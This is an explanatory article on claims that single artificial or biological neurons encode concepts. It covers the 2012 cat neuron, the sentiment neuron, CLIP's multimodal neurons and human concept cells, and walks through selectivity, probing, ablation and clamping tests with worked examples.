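# Famous claims that a single neuron encodes a concept: the cat neuron, the sentiment neuron and CLIP's multimodal neurons

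## What it means to say that one neuron encodes a concept, and how to test it

An artificial neural network is a computer model made of many simple units called neurons. Training sets the strength of the connections between them, and no engineer assigns a neuron its job. Three results popularized the idea that a single neuron can stand for something a person would recognize. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011; presented at a conference in 2012) reported that a network trained at Google on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos had a neuron that responded to cat faces. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported that an OpenAI model of Amazon reviews had a neuron whose value tracked whether a review was favourable. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*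 (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Each of these neurons responded to one person or theme, such as Spider-Man, in several forms.

If a neuron encodes a concept in a strong sense, researchers could check that neuron to find out whether the network has detected the concept in an input, and perhaps correct the network by changing the neuron. A label that holds only weakly may describe a few striking examples but little of what the neuron does on other inputs.

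### Neurons, layers and activations

Neural networks compute in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives figures for a toy layer. Suppose the previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 computes 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67, and fires. Its neighbour, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, computes −3.02, which the activation rule turns into zero. Both activations depend on the input, so a claim about what a neuron encodes is a claim about how its activation varies across inputs, and sometimes also about how the rest of the network uses it.

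Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. In image networks it often means a whole filter, which some researchers call a channel. A filter is a set of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture, so its output is a map rather than one number. For language models, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron, which gives 768 neurons for one layer of the base version of the language model BERT. They define a concept loosely as a coherent fragment of knowledge, which would include city names or words that end in "-ed".

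### Three readings of the claim

The claim that neuron X encodes concept C can mean three things. A claim of selectivity is that X responds to C and not to other things. A claim of exclusivity is that X alone carries the information about C. A claim about causal role is that the model uses X when it deals with C, so that changing the activation of X changes the output.

A neuron can have any one of these three properties without the other two. If a network has twenty neurons that each fire only on cats, every one is perfectly selective, but none is exclusive, because the other nineteen would make up for the loss of any one. If the next layer also gives all twenty a weight of zero, they have no causal role either. In another network, one neuron might fire on both cats and lorries, while no other neuron's activation differs between cats and everything else. That neuron is exclusive but not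 selective, and if it had no outgoing connections it would have no causal role. A neuron that fires on every furry animal, in a layer with many others like it, is neither selective nor exclusive, but it may still tip the network's answer towards "cat" on an ambiguous photograph.

Researchers differ on how much of this the word "encodes" should cover. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) shows that the information a model's activations encode is not the same as the information the model uses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) adopts this distinction and tests each side separately. Some philosophers set stricter conditions for the related word "represents". *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that activations represent a property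 only if the system uses their information to perform its task and they could in principle misrepresent that property. By that standard, a cat-selective neuron whose output the next layer does not use would not represent cats. The 2025 paper objects that tying the conditions to a particular task makes such verdicts less general, and it drops the requirement that activations could misrepresent the property.

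### Other ways to store a concept

In a distributed representation, many neurons jointly encode a concept, and no single neuron's activation is enough to tell whether the concept is present. For example, suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and 1 for pictures of cats, 1 and 0 for dogs, and 0 and 1 for birds. Neither neuron is selective for cats, but their sum reaches 2 only when the picture shows a cat.

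A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, like the imaginary neuron for cats and lorries. Calling that one a cat neuron would be accurate but incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero. Because these are related, it is a multimodal neuron, which responds to photographs, drawings and written names of the same subject. Whether things count as one subject or two is partly a matter of judgement.

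Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. The overlaps do little harm as long as only a few of the concepts occur in any one input. A network that stores 5,000 concepts in 1,000 neurons must use some neurons for more than one concept, so *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) treats polysemantic neurons as a logical consequence of superposition. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though, because a network with neurons to spare could still spread each concept over several of them.

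The grandmother cell, at the opposite extreme, is a hypothetical brain cell that fires for one person or object and nothing else. Recordings from human patients later renewed discussion of the idea.

### A worked example

In a set of a million pictures, 1,000 of which show cats, a neuron might fire on 500 of the cat pictures and 200 of the others.

| | Cat | No cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 500 | 200 | 700 |
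| Neuron silent | 500 | 998,800 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that are on cats, here 500 out of 700, or 71%. Recall is the share of cats on which it fires, here 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. Huang and colleagues swap the two terms, as does *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), because they treat the label "cat" as the prediction and the neuron's firing as the fact to be predicted.

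Precision depends heavily on the proportion of cat pictures in the test set. This neuron fires on only 0.02% of pictures without a cat, so on a test set of 1,000 cats and 1,000 other pictures it would fire correctly about 500 times and, on average, falsely less than once. Its precision would be close to 100%, although the neuron has not changed. Accuracy is an even worse measure for a rare concept. The neuron sorts 99.93% of the million pictures correctly, but a neuron that never fired would still sort 99.90% correctly.

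Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 such measures by corrupting the labels, either deleting half of a concept's labels at random or adding as many false ones. A sound measure's score should drop in both cases. Accuracy failed both checks, while precision and recall each failed one. Five measures passed both, including intersection over union, which divides the number of cat pictures that make the neuron fire by the number of pictures that show a cat or make the neuron fire. In this example, that is 500 out of 1,200, or 42%.

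Measures of this kind can't show whether the model needs the neuron. Two networks could have identical values in the table above but use the neuron differently. The later layers of one might not use it at all, with thirty other neurons detecting the cats it misses, while the other network might be able to answer "cat" only through this neuron.

### Tests of what makes a neuron fire

The quickest way to name a neuron is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. These top-activating examples give evidence of selectivity only at the upper end of the neuron's range. In the worked example, the 60 strongest firings could all be cats, and someone who looked only at those would miss the 200 false firings and the 500 missed cats. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured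 a real case in the image classifier AlexNet. Of the 60 pictures that activated one neuron most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies. But the data contained 1,241 monarch pictures, and 72 of them left the neuron at exactly zero. Goh and colleagues also report that neurons sometimes behave in distinctly different ways at medium and strong activations.

Looking only at top examples can also lead people to choose names that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pets, meaning dogs and cats. Its top examples are all pets, but they are also all animals, so a rater who sees only those examples will accept "animal" as readily as "pet". To rule out "animal", the rater would need to see that the neuron doesn't fire on bears or flamingos.

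Feature visualization uses optimization instead of searching a dataset. A program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the neuron's activation. Like the dataset search, this gives evidence about selectivity, and it can reveal a pattern that the dataset lacks. However, the resulting image may not resemble anything the neuron responds to in practice. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat an example in which a neuron responds to pictures of random noise. The optimization produces a plain grey square, which is the average of all such pictures but looks like none of them. They argue that both methods encourage people to assume that the picture is representative of the neuron, that the neuron is responsible for some well-defined part of the task, and that the neuron is representative of the network. A picture does not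 establish any of these assumptions. For instance, Gale and colleagues found that a recognizable visualization did not imply high selectivity.

To measure how selective a neuron is for cats, a researcher can pick a cut-off, label every input that activates the neuron above it a cat, and score the labels over the whole dataset. Le and colleagues tried 20 evenly spaced cut-offs for each neuron and reported the best accuracy. On their test sets, a rule that always answered "no" would have scored 64.8%, so an accuracy in the seventies is less impressive than it sounds. The best score from a search over many neurons and cut-offs is also likely to be partly luck, unless it holds up on new data. Comparing average activations can mislead too. The class selectivity index in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compares a neuron's mean activation on one class with its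 mean on all the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gale and colleagues' butterfly neuron scores above 0.9 on a close variant of this index, even though it misses many butterflies.

### Tests of where the information sits

Testing whether only one neuron encodes a concept requires examining the other neurons too, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation in a layer. A researcher can train a probe on one neuron, on the whole layer, or on everything except one neuron, and these comparisons are easy to confuse. Radford and colleagues classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly with a threshold on the sentiment neuron and 92.88% with all 4,096 neurons. The small gap shows that the other 4,095 neurons add little to the sentiment neuron. Radford and colleagues took it to suggest that this neuron held almost all of the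 model's information about sentiment, but the other neurons might hold the same information. Testing that requires a probe trained without the sentiment neuron.

The result also depends on the penalty that most probes place on large weights. An L1 penalty drives most weights to zero and leaves a few large ones, whereas an L2 penalty spreads weight over groups of neurons that vary together. Sajjad and colleagues point out that this choice directly affects which neurons come out as important, so a single large weight under an L1 penalty is partly a product of the method. A flexible probe may also memorize the labels instead of detecting what the network has learned. Even when a probe does find information in the network, the network may not use it. Antverg and Belinkov add that researchers often rank neurons with a probe and then evaluate the ranking with the same probe, which confuses the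 quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe.

Another test compares single neurons with random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of a layer's neurons, to see whether single neurons are special at all. With the toy layer's two activations, 0.67 and 0, random weights of 0.6 and −0.8 give 0.40. We can collect top-activating examples for this sum just as we would for a neuron. If random sums are as selective as neurons, a neuron's consistent top examples are no evidence that the network stores concepts neuron by neuron. A fair comparison takes the directions from the same layer and searches equally many of each, so the best of 10,000 neurons should be compared with the best of 10,000 random directions. Le and colleagues compared their best neuron with the best of 100,000 random image patches, which they compared directly with the test pictures. That baseline shows that the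 network improves on raw pixels, but not whether its neurons do better than other directions in the layer.

Failing to find a neuron for a concept does not prove that the model lacks the concept. OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron in CLIP, although the model could often recognize photographs taken there. OpenAI suspected that the information was encoded along a direction in the model's activation space, or in a more complicated form.

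### Two kinds of ablation, and clamping

Ablation means removing a neuron to see how the network does without it. Researchers use the word for two procedures that test different things, and much confusion about famous neurons comes from treating the two procedures as one.

To test whether only one neuron carries information about a concept, a researcher can record the layer's activations, remove that neuron's column and train a new probe on the rest. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) did this with the sentiment neuron in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. If the new probe does as well as one trained with the neuron included, other neurons carry the information too. The experiment doesn't show what the network uses, because the network itself never runs without the neuron.

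The other procedure tests whether the neuron has a causal role in the model's output. The researcher fixes the neuron's activation at zero, or at its average, leaves the model's weights alone and checks whether the output changes. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier in which zeroing a single unit for snow lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

Removing a neuron from a probe's inputs can have no effect when removing it from the running model does, and vice versa. Suppose nineteen other neurons duplicate a cat neuron, but the next layer uses only the original. Without the original, a retrained probe would lose no accuracy because it can learn new weights for the duplicates, but the running model would fail on cats because its weights stay fixed. If instead the cat neuron has no duplicates and the next layer doesn't use it, removing it lowers the probe's accuracy to chance but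 doesn't change the model's answers.

Ablating a neuron in the running model can also mislead. When several neurons have the same function, removing one may change nothing even though the group is essential. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) mentions such redundancy as a reason why single ablations are hard to interpret, and a large network has too many possible groups to test them all. Overall accuracy can hide an effect too. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) cites a finding that removing class-selective neurons can reduce accuracy on particular classes while gains on other classes leave the total unchanged. Ablation can also make a neuron seem more important to a concept than it is. If the neuron's activation is rarely near zero in normal operation, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they seldom receive, and the damage may have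 little to do with the concept. Fixing the activation at its average reduces that risk.

Clamping holds the neuron at a chosen value while the model runs. Radford and colleagues clamped the sentiment neuron while their model generated reviews, which came out mostly positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1. This is direct evidence that the neuron affects the output, and unlike ablation, it shows in which direction. It does not show how much the neuron contributes when it isn't clamped, since a constant extreme value may be far from the values it normally takes. It also does not rule out that clamping other neurons would work just as well.

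Huang and colleagues use a gentler variant, which sets the neuron to a value it took on a real input. Their example is the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron encodes the year, giving it the value it had for the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They applied the method to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model whose neurons GPT-4 had labelled. Swapping the values of large sets of neurons changed the answers, but they found no task on which swapping a single neuron's value did. They concede that a failed swap is evidence against a label but does not refute it, because some task they did not try might still depend on that neuron.

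## Neurons for Halle Berry and Jennifer Aniston in the human brain

The best-known evidence for a neuron that represents one person comes from human patients, and both the cat paper and the CLIP paper used it to frame their own findings. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported neurons that fired for very different pictures of the same celebrity or landmark and, in a few cases, for the written name.

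### Recording single cells in patients

The study's subjects were eight patients with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in their brains for seven to ten days to find out where the seizures began. Fine wires at the electrode tips also picked up the firing of individual cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. The surgeons chose where to place the electrodes solely on medical grounds, so the researchers could record only from cells that happened to be near the wires.

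In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects on a laptop. The researchers quickly identified the pictures that had made at least one cell fire. In a later session, they showed three to eight different views of the person or thing in each of those pictures, so they tested the cells mostly on new pictures. Later sessions used 89 pictures on average, each shown six times for one second at a time.

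The researchers counted each unit's spikes (electrical pulses) between 0.3 and 1 second after a picture appeared. A unit counted as responding if its median number of spikes over the six showings was at least two and exceeded the average before the picture by more than five standard deviations. Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. Only 343 of the 993 units were single cells. The other 650 were mixed signals from neighbouring cells that the researchers could not separate.

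To test whether a unit responded to a person and not just to one photograph, the researchers measured how well its firing separated all pictures of that person from all other pictures. They gradually lowered a cut-off for the number of spikes and plotted the share of the person's pictures above it against the share of other pictures above it. The area under this curve is 1 if every picture of the person produced more spikes than any other picture, and about 0.5 if the firing was unrelated to the person. Unlike precision, this area does not depend on what proportion of the pictures show the person. A unit passed if its area was larger than the areas for 99 random sets of the same number of pictures.

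Fifty-one units passed, of which 38 responded to people and the rest to landmarks, animals or foods. Only 30 of the 51 were single cells. Eight units responded to two different subjects. Six of those eight were mixed signals, so some of them may have combined two cells that each responded to one subject.

### What the two cells responded to

The Jennifer Aniston cell was in one patient's left hippocampus. It fired for all seven photographs of the actress alone, with nearly five spikes on average, and was almost silent before they appeared. None of the other 80 pictures produced a significant response. The cell's area under the curve was a perfect 1.00, but the analysis did not count photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt as pictures of her. The cell did not respond to those photographs, so counting them would have lowered the score.

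The Halle Berry cell, in another patient's right hippocampus, responded to a wider range of forms. It fired for photographs of Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters "Halle Berry", but not for pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. Visual features shared by the photographs could not explain the response to the letters. Few units responded to both a person and their written name. In the 18 of 21 sessions that included written names, the researchers found eight units that responded to an individual and to that individual's name but to no other name.

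Another unit, a mixed signal, fired for the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The unit may therefore have responded to what the patient believed the building was, although a resemblance between the buildings could explain both the mistake and the firing.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. They defined an invariant unit as one that fires mainly, but not necessarily only, for one subject. They pointed out that some units responded to more than one subject, and that the pictures shown in half an hour cover a tiny part of what a person can recognize. They also reasoned that if a picture that activates a cell can be found in so short a time, many other pictures would probably activate it too.

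### Estimating how many things drive one cell

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, quantified that last argument using 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. An average session recorded 42 units and showed 88 pictures. If a person could recognize 10,000 things and each cell fired for exactly one, the expected number of responding units per session would be 42 × 88 / 10,000, or about 0.4. Waydo and colleagues found 7.9.

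Waydo and colleagues used their own method to estimate *a*, the fraction of all the things a person can recognize that make a given cell fire. They first treated every value of *a* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a cell then responds to *s* of *S* pictures, the probability of each value becomes proportional to *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*). For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value is 1% and the average is about 2%. For a cell that responds to none of the 100, the average is still about 1%, because 100 pictures can't rule out a small *a*. But if dozens of cells in the same session respond to nothing, a lower value becomes more plausible, so they analysed all the units in a session together.

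The average estimate of *a* across the sessions was 0.54%. If an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The region has roughly one billion neurons, so about five million would respond to each thing. On this estimate, a cell that fired only for Halle Berry among 88 pictures would probably also fire for dozens of things the patient wasn't shown, and millions of other cells would also fire for Berry.

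The estimate is rough. With a cut-off of three standard deviations instead of five, it more than doubles, to 1.2%. It also assumes that all cells have the same *a*, which does not fit the data well. If *a* were 0.54% for every cell, about 16 units per session should have responded to about 18 pictures. The number of pictures that produced a response was close, at 16.4, but only half the predicted number of units responded. The responses were therefore concentrated in fewer cells than predicted, and some cells may be much more selective than others. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, described how to infer the whole range of selectivity in a population. They argued that grandmother cells can be part of an efficient code as long as other cells encode the same input in a distributed way.

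Waydo and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound, mainly because they used pictures of things the patients knew well and because electrodes miss silent cells. They also considered that the cells might signal how familiar or recent something is. In that case, each cell might respond to only one or a few of perhaps several hundred things the memory system is tracking at the time.

### Grandmother cells or sparse coding

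In sparse coding, each thing activates a small fraction of the cells, and each cell responds to a small fraction of things. This is between grandmother-cell coding and a representation spread over most of the population. Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues argued in *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008) that the recordings fit sparse coding. They estimated that about two in every 1,000 cells, or around two million cells, respond to a familiar thing.

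The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended the grandmother cell in 2009. He argued that such a cell must code for only one thing but can respond to several. It may respond weakly to people who resemble grandmother, as long as it fires above some threshold only for her. In a later post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he complains that critics keep attacking a theory nobody holds, in which the brain has a cell for every face or scene a person could ever see. He says the actual theory covers only familiar things.

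Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that nobody can show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. They also rejected Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 things in Waydo's estimate might all be the same person. The estimate counts distinct things, so if each cell responded to only one, *a* would be one divided by the number of things a person knows. Even the low value of 0.2% would then mean people know only 500 things. This objection is strong if the cells identify objects, but weaker if they track a few hundred currently relevant items, as Waydo and colleagues thought possible.

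Plaut and McClelland also asked what counts as one thing. People can recognize a piece of toast they have never seen, so a "toast cell" would have to cover a whole class and could not distinguish kinds of toast. Bowers answered that people need a separate cell for a particular tulip only if they can tell it from other tulips. The activity of many other cells could supply the detail. That answer makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because a defender can always say that a cell that responds to two people encodes a broader category.

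In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) proposed placing the rival coding schemes on one scale and measuring where each brain area falls. This avoids arguments over labels but doesn't answer Bowers's question about what a cell codes for.

In a 2013 *Scientific American* article, *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch explained why they preferred the term "concept cell". A concept cell responds to one person or thing in many forms, including the written and spoken name, and may also respond to a few closely related ones. The article distinguishes two versions of the grandmother cell. The first is exclusivity, where only one neuron responds to a concept. This is very unlikely, because researchers would have had almost no chance of finding the Aniston neuron if it were one in a billion. The second is selectivity, where many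 neurons might respond to Aniston but each responds to nothing else. No experiment can confirm this, because none can show a patient everything. The headline on the magazine's website is much stronger than the article, which estimates that up to a million cells fire for one concept.

### Responses to associated people

The next day, the researchers tested the Aniston cell again with more pictures related to her, and it also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, add that the cell did not respond to the rest of the cast. They conclude that it reflected an association from the patient's own experience, not the category "*Friends* actors". They also describe a cell that fired for Mr. T, his written name and Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three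 actors appeared in the *Rocky* films.

Such associations can form quickly. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe experiments in which patients learned to pair a picture that made a cell fire with one that did not. Afterwards, the cell fired for both. Associations also occur with smells. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a cell that responded to the smell, picture and written name of liquorice, and to the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice sweets.

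In 2025, Cao and colleagues proposed another explanation for shared responses, in which certain cells in the hippocampus and amygdala respond to faces with similar visual features. One cell could then respond to two people because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that Cao and colleagues showed each picture only once and set the threshold for a response at two standard deviations, which could produce many false positives. They also argue that responses after 438 milliseconds come too late for visual perception. Appearance does not easily explain Arruda and Quian Quiroga's own best examples, since Mr. T and Lundgren look little alike and a written name does not resemble either man's face. But a few examples do not show how common each kind of response is.

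### Responses in different contexts

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether a cell's response to a person changes with the situation. Nine patients learned four short stories, two about each of two people or, in some sessions, two places. In one story, the narrator meets the actor Jackie Chan at a waterfall. Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places while patients learned the stories, and 32 of these responded about equally in both stories about that person or place. When patients retold the stories from memory, 16 of the 22 units that the researchers could still analyse distinguished between the people or places, and none distinguished between the two stories about the same one.

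During learning, a classifier that used all the recorded units identified the person or place 84% of the time, but the story only 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for each. Patients saw the same photograph of a person in both stories, which could have made the responses more alike. The results from retelling, when no such photograph was on the screen, make that explanation less likely.

Other cells may represent the context. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) found separate groups of neurons for content and context when patients compared pictures. Context there meant the question on the laptop screen, as SciTechDaily's *Rewriting the rules scientists solve an episodic memory mystery* explains, so the results do not directly contradict those of Rey and colleagues. In *Single neurons in the human medial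 temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) reported that cells changed what they represented between a navigation task and a memory task, which is harder to reconcile with the findings of Rey and colleagues. In the study by Rey and colleagues, 31 of the 33 responsive units also responded when patients simply looked at the pictures.

Information can also be read from the joint activity of many cells in this region, not only from concept cells. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (*Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, 2019) recorded 4,917 units while patients viewed pictures from ten categories. Classifiers trained on the cells' joint activity could identify the category of pictures that were not in the training data.

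### No one removed the cell

All these studies recorded the activity of cells while patients looked, listened or remembered. None silenced the Aniston cell to test whether the patient could still recognize her, or made it fire to test whether she came to mind. The recordings are evidence that the cells respond selectively, but they don't show whether the cells help cause recognition or recall.

The nearest evidence comes from an epilepsy patient known as H.M., who lost far more than a single cell. In 1953 a surgeon removed his hippocampus and neighbouring tissue on both sides of the brain. H.M. could still recognize familiar people but could no longer form lasting new memories. From this, Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch infer in Scientific American that the patient with the Aniston cell did not need it to recognize the actress, but that the cell was critical for forming new memories about her.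 H.M.'s case supports that role for the region as a whole. It can't show that any one cell is critical, and their own estimate of up to a million cells per concept makes that unlikely.

The neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin imagined the missing experiment in a story he told students in 1969. A surgeon removes several thousand neurons one by one, and the patient forgets his mother. Even in the story, removing a single neuron is not enough to erase the memory. The team that ran the 2026 study of content and context has not yet tried such an intervention in practice. Its press release, carried by AlphaGalileo, lists a next step: deliberately disrupting the interaction between the neurons to see whether people then fail to retrieve the right memory.

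## The cat neuron of 2012

The patients in the brain recordings had seen faces all their lives, and people had often told them whose faces they were. Le and colleagues wanted to know whether an artificial network could develop a neuron selective for faces from pictures alone. They presented this as a test of whether a grandmother cell's selectivity could arise without teaching. If it could, a baby might learn to group faces together by seeing many of them. Most of their experiments concerned human faces, and the cat neuron came from a short follow-up with different test pictures.

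### A network trained to rebuild its input

The training data were 10 million colour images of 200 by 200 pixels, each a frame from a different YouTube video. Le and colleagues ran a standard face detector on 100,000 random patches of these images and found faces in fewer than 3%, but they gave no similar count for cats.

The network was a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input from its own activations, and training a sparse one also favours having few units active at once. Today "sparse autoencoder" usually means a network that researchers train on another network's activations.

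The nine layers consisted of three steps, repeated three times. In the filtering step, each neuron computed a weighted sum over a small region of 18 by 18 pixels. Unlike most image networks, this one had separate weights at each position. If it learned to detect a cat's ear in one part of the frame, it could not use the same weights to detect one elsewhere.

The pooling step squares neighbouring filter outputs, adds them up and takes the square root, which makes the result less sensitive to small movements. Le (2012), in *Tera-scale deep learning*, gives an example with two filters that detect the same edge in adjacent places. The filters output 1 and 0 if the edge is in the first place, and 0 and 1 if it is in the second, so the pooled value is 1 either way. The third step, local contrast normalization, subtracts a weighted average of the surrounding values and divides by their overall size,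 so that faint and strong versions of a pattern give similar outputs.

For each of the three stages, training minimized this quantity, summed over all images:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

Here x is the stage's input, W₁ contains the filter weights, and W₂ contains the weights that reconstruct the input from the filter outputs. Hⱼ contains the fixed, equal weights that pooling unit j uses to sum the squared filter outputs. The constant λ, which Le and colleagues set to 0.1, balances the two terms, and ε is another constant.

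The first term is the squared error of the copy, so it rewards filters that preserve enough information to rebuild the input. The second term adds up the pooled outputs, so it rewards describing an image with few active pooling units. Suppose four filters each output 1. Leaving out the constants, the second term is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 if they belong to four different pooling units, but only √4 = 2 if they share one. Training therefore tends to group filters that respond together. Neither term refers to cats or any other category, and neither rewards a neuron for being a good detector.

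The network had about one billion trainable weights, compared with about 10 million in other large networks of the time. Le and colleagues trained five copies at once on different parts of the data, splitting each copy across 169 machines. The copies exchanged updates through shared servers. The run took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Le's slides give 2,000 machines and a week. Another version of the paper gives those figures for a later training run on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, which may explain the discrepancy.

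### How the researchers found the neuron

The trained network's neurons had no labels, so the researchers had to search for a cat neuron. They took 10,000 pictures of cat faces from an existing dataset and added 18,409 random pictures from ImageNet. They scored every neuron by its best accuracy over 20 cut-offs, and the highest scorer became the cat neuron.

Le and colleagues found the face neuron in the same way, using 13,026 faces and 23,974 other pictures. For the human body neuron, they used 13,026 pictures with people and 23,974 without, all from one set of black-and-white street images. They kept the proportions the same in all three tests, so always answering "no" is correct 64.8% of the time in each.

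| Highest accuracy | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron, no contrast normalization | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best neuron | 81.7% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

The best linear filter is whichever of the 100,000 random image patches performed best. The paper gives the cat neuron's accuracy as 74.8% in the text but 74.6% in the table that lists these baselines, a difference of about 57 pictures.

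Training improved the best cat score by 8.6 percentage points. Most of that gain came from the later layers, since the best first-layer neuron did slightly worse than the best image patch. A large dataset was not enough by itself. Le and colleagues also trained other methods without labels, using 1,000 machines for three days. More ordinary deep autoencoders reached 67.5% and 68.3% on cats, and K-means clustering reached 68.5%, although it used images shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels.

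To see what the neurons responded to, the researchers looked at the test pictures that activated each neuron most. They also used feature visualization, which optimizes an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and held the image's overall intensity fixed. For the cat neuron, this produced the ghostly cat face that became the project's emblem.

### Removing faces from the training data

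To test whether the face neuron depended on faces in the training data, Le and colleagues used a face detector to remove every training image that contained a face, then trained the network again. The best neuron's accuracy on faces fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below the 74.0% of the best linear filter. This is good evidence that the original network had learned something specific from faces, but it is not conclusive, because images with faces usually show other parts of people too, and removing them also made the dataset smaller.

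The control also shows that a neuron can beat the rule of always answering "no" without learning the concept. After training on almost no faces, some neuron beat that rule by 7.7 points on the face test, compared with 10 points for the cat neuron on the cat test. However, the face test seems to have been easier, since a raw image patch scored 74.0% on it, and the cat neuron beat the best patch on the cat test by about seven points. Training without cat pictures would have shown how much of the cat neuron's score depended on seeing cats, but Le and colleagues report no such run.

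Le and colleagues also tested whether the face neuron still responded when a face changed size, position or angle. For size and position, they altered ten face pictures and plotted the neuron's average response. Le's slides show sizes from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original and shifts of up to 20 pixels. For rotation, they used ten sequences of photographs in which a head turns by up to 90 degrees. They concluded that the neuron was robust to all three changes. But an average over ten faces can hide failures on individual faces, and it doesn't show whether other objects produced the same response. In their conclusion, they describe the cat and body neurons as robust to the same changes, but they report these tests only for the face neuron.

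### What an accuracy of 74.8% means

The neuron classified 28,409 test pictures with 74.8% accuracy, making about 7,160 errors. Always answering "no" would have made 10,000 errors, one for each cat picture, so the neuron made a little over a quarter fewer.

Accuracy alone does not show how many of those errors were missed cats and how many were false alarms. Le and colleagues plotted the neuron's activations for cats and for other pictures but did not report the share of cats it detected. The following table is only an illustration, with three assumed values for that share and the other figures calculated from the total of 7,160 errors.

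| Share of cats caught (assumed) | False alarms among 18,409 other pictures | Precision on the test set | Precision if 1 picture in 100 shows a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 160 | 95% | 26% |
| 50% | about 2,160 | 70% | 4% |
| 80% | about 5,160 | 61% | 3% |

In the middle row, the neuron misses 5,000 cats, so the other 2,160 errors must be false alarms, or 11.7% of the pictures without a cat. The neuron fires on 7,160 pictures, of which 5,000 show cats, so its precision is 70%. If only 100 pictures in 10,000 showed a cat, the neuron would catch 50 of them and fire falsely on about 1,160 of the other 9,900, so its precision would be about 4%.

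More than one in three pictures in the test set showed a cat, so the neuron looks much more reliable there than it would be on ordinary pictures. It could be more precise, as in the top row, but it would then miss most of the cats.

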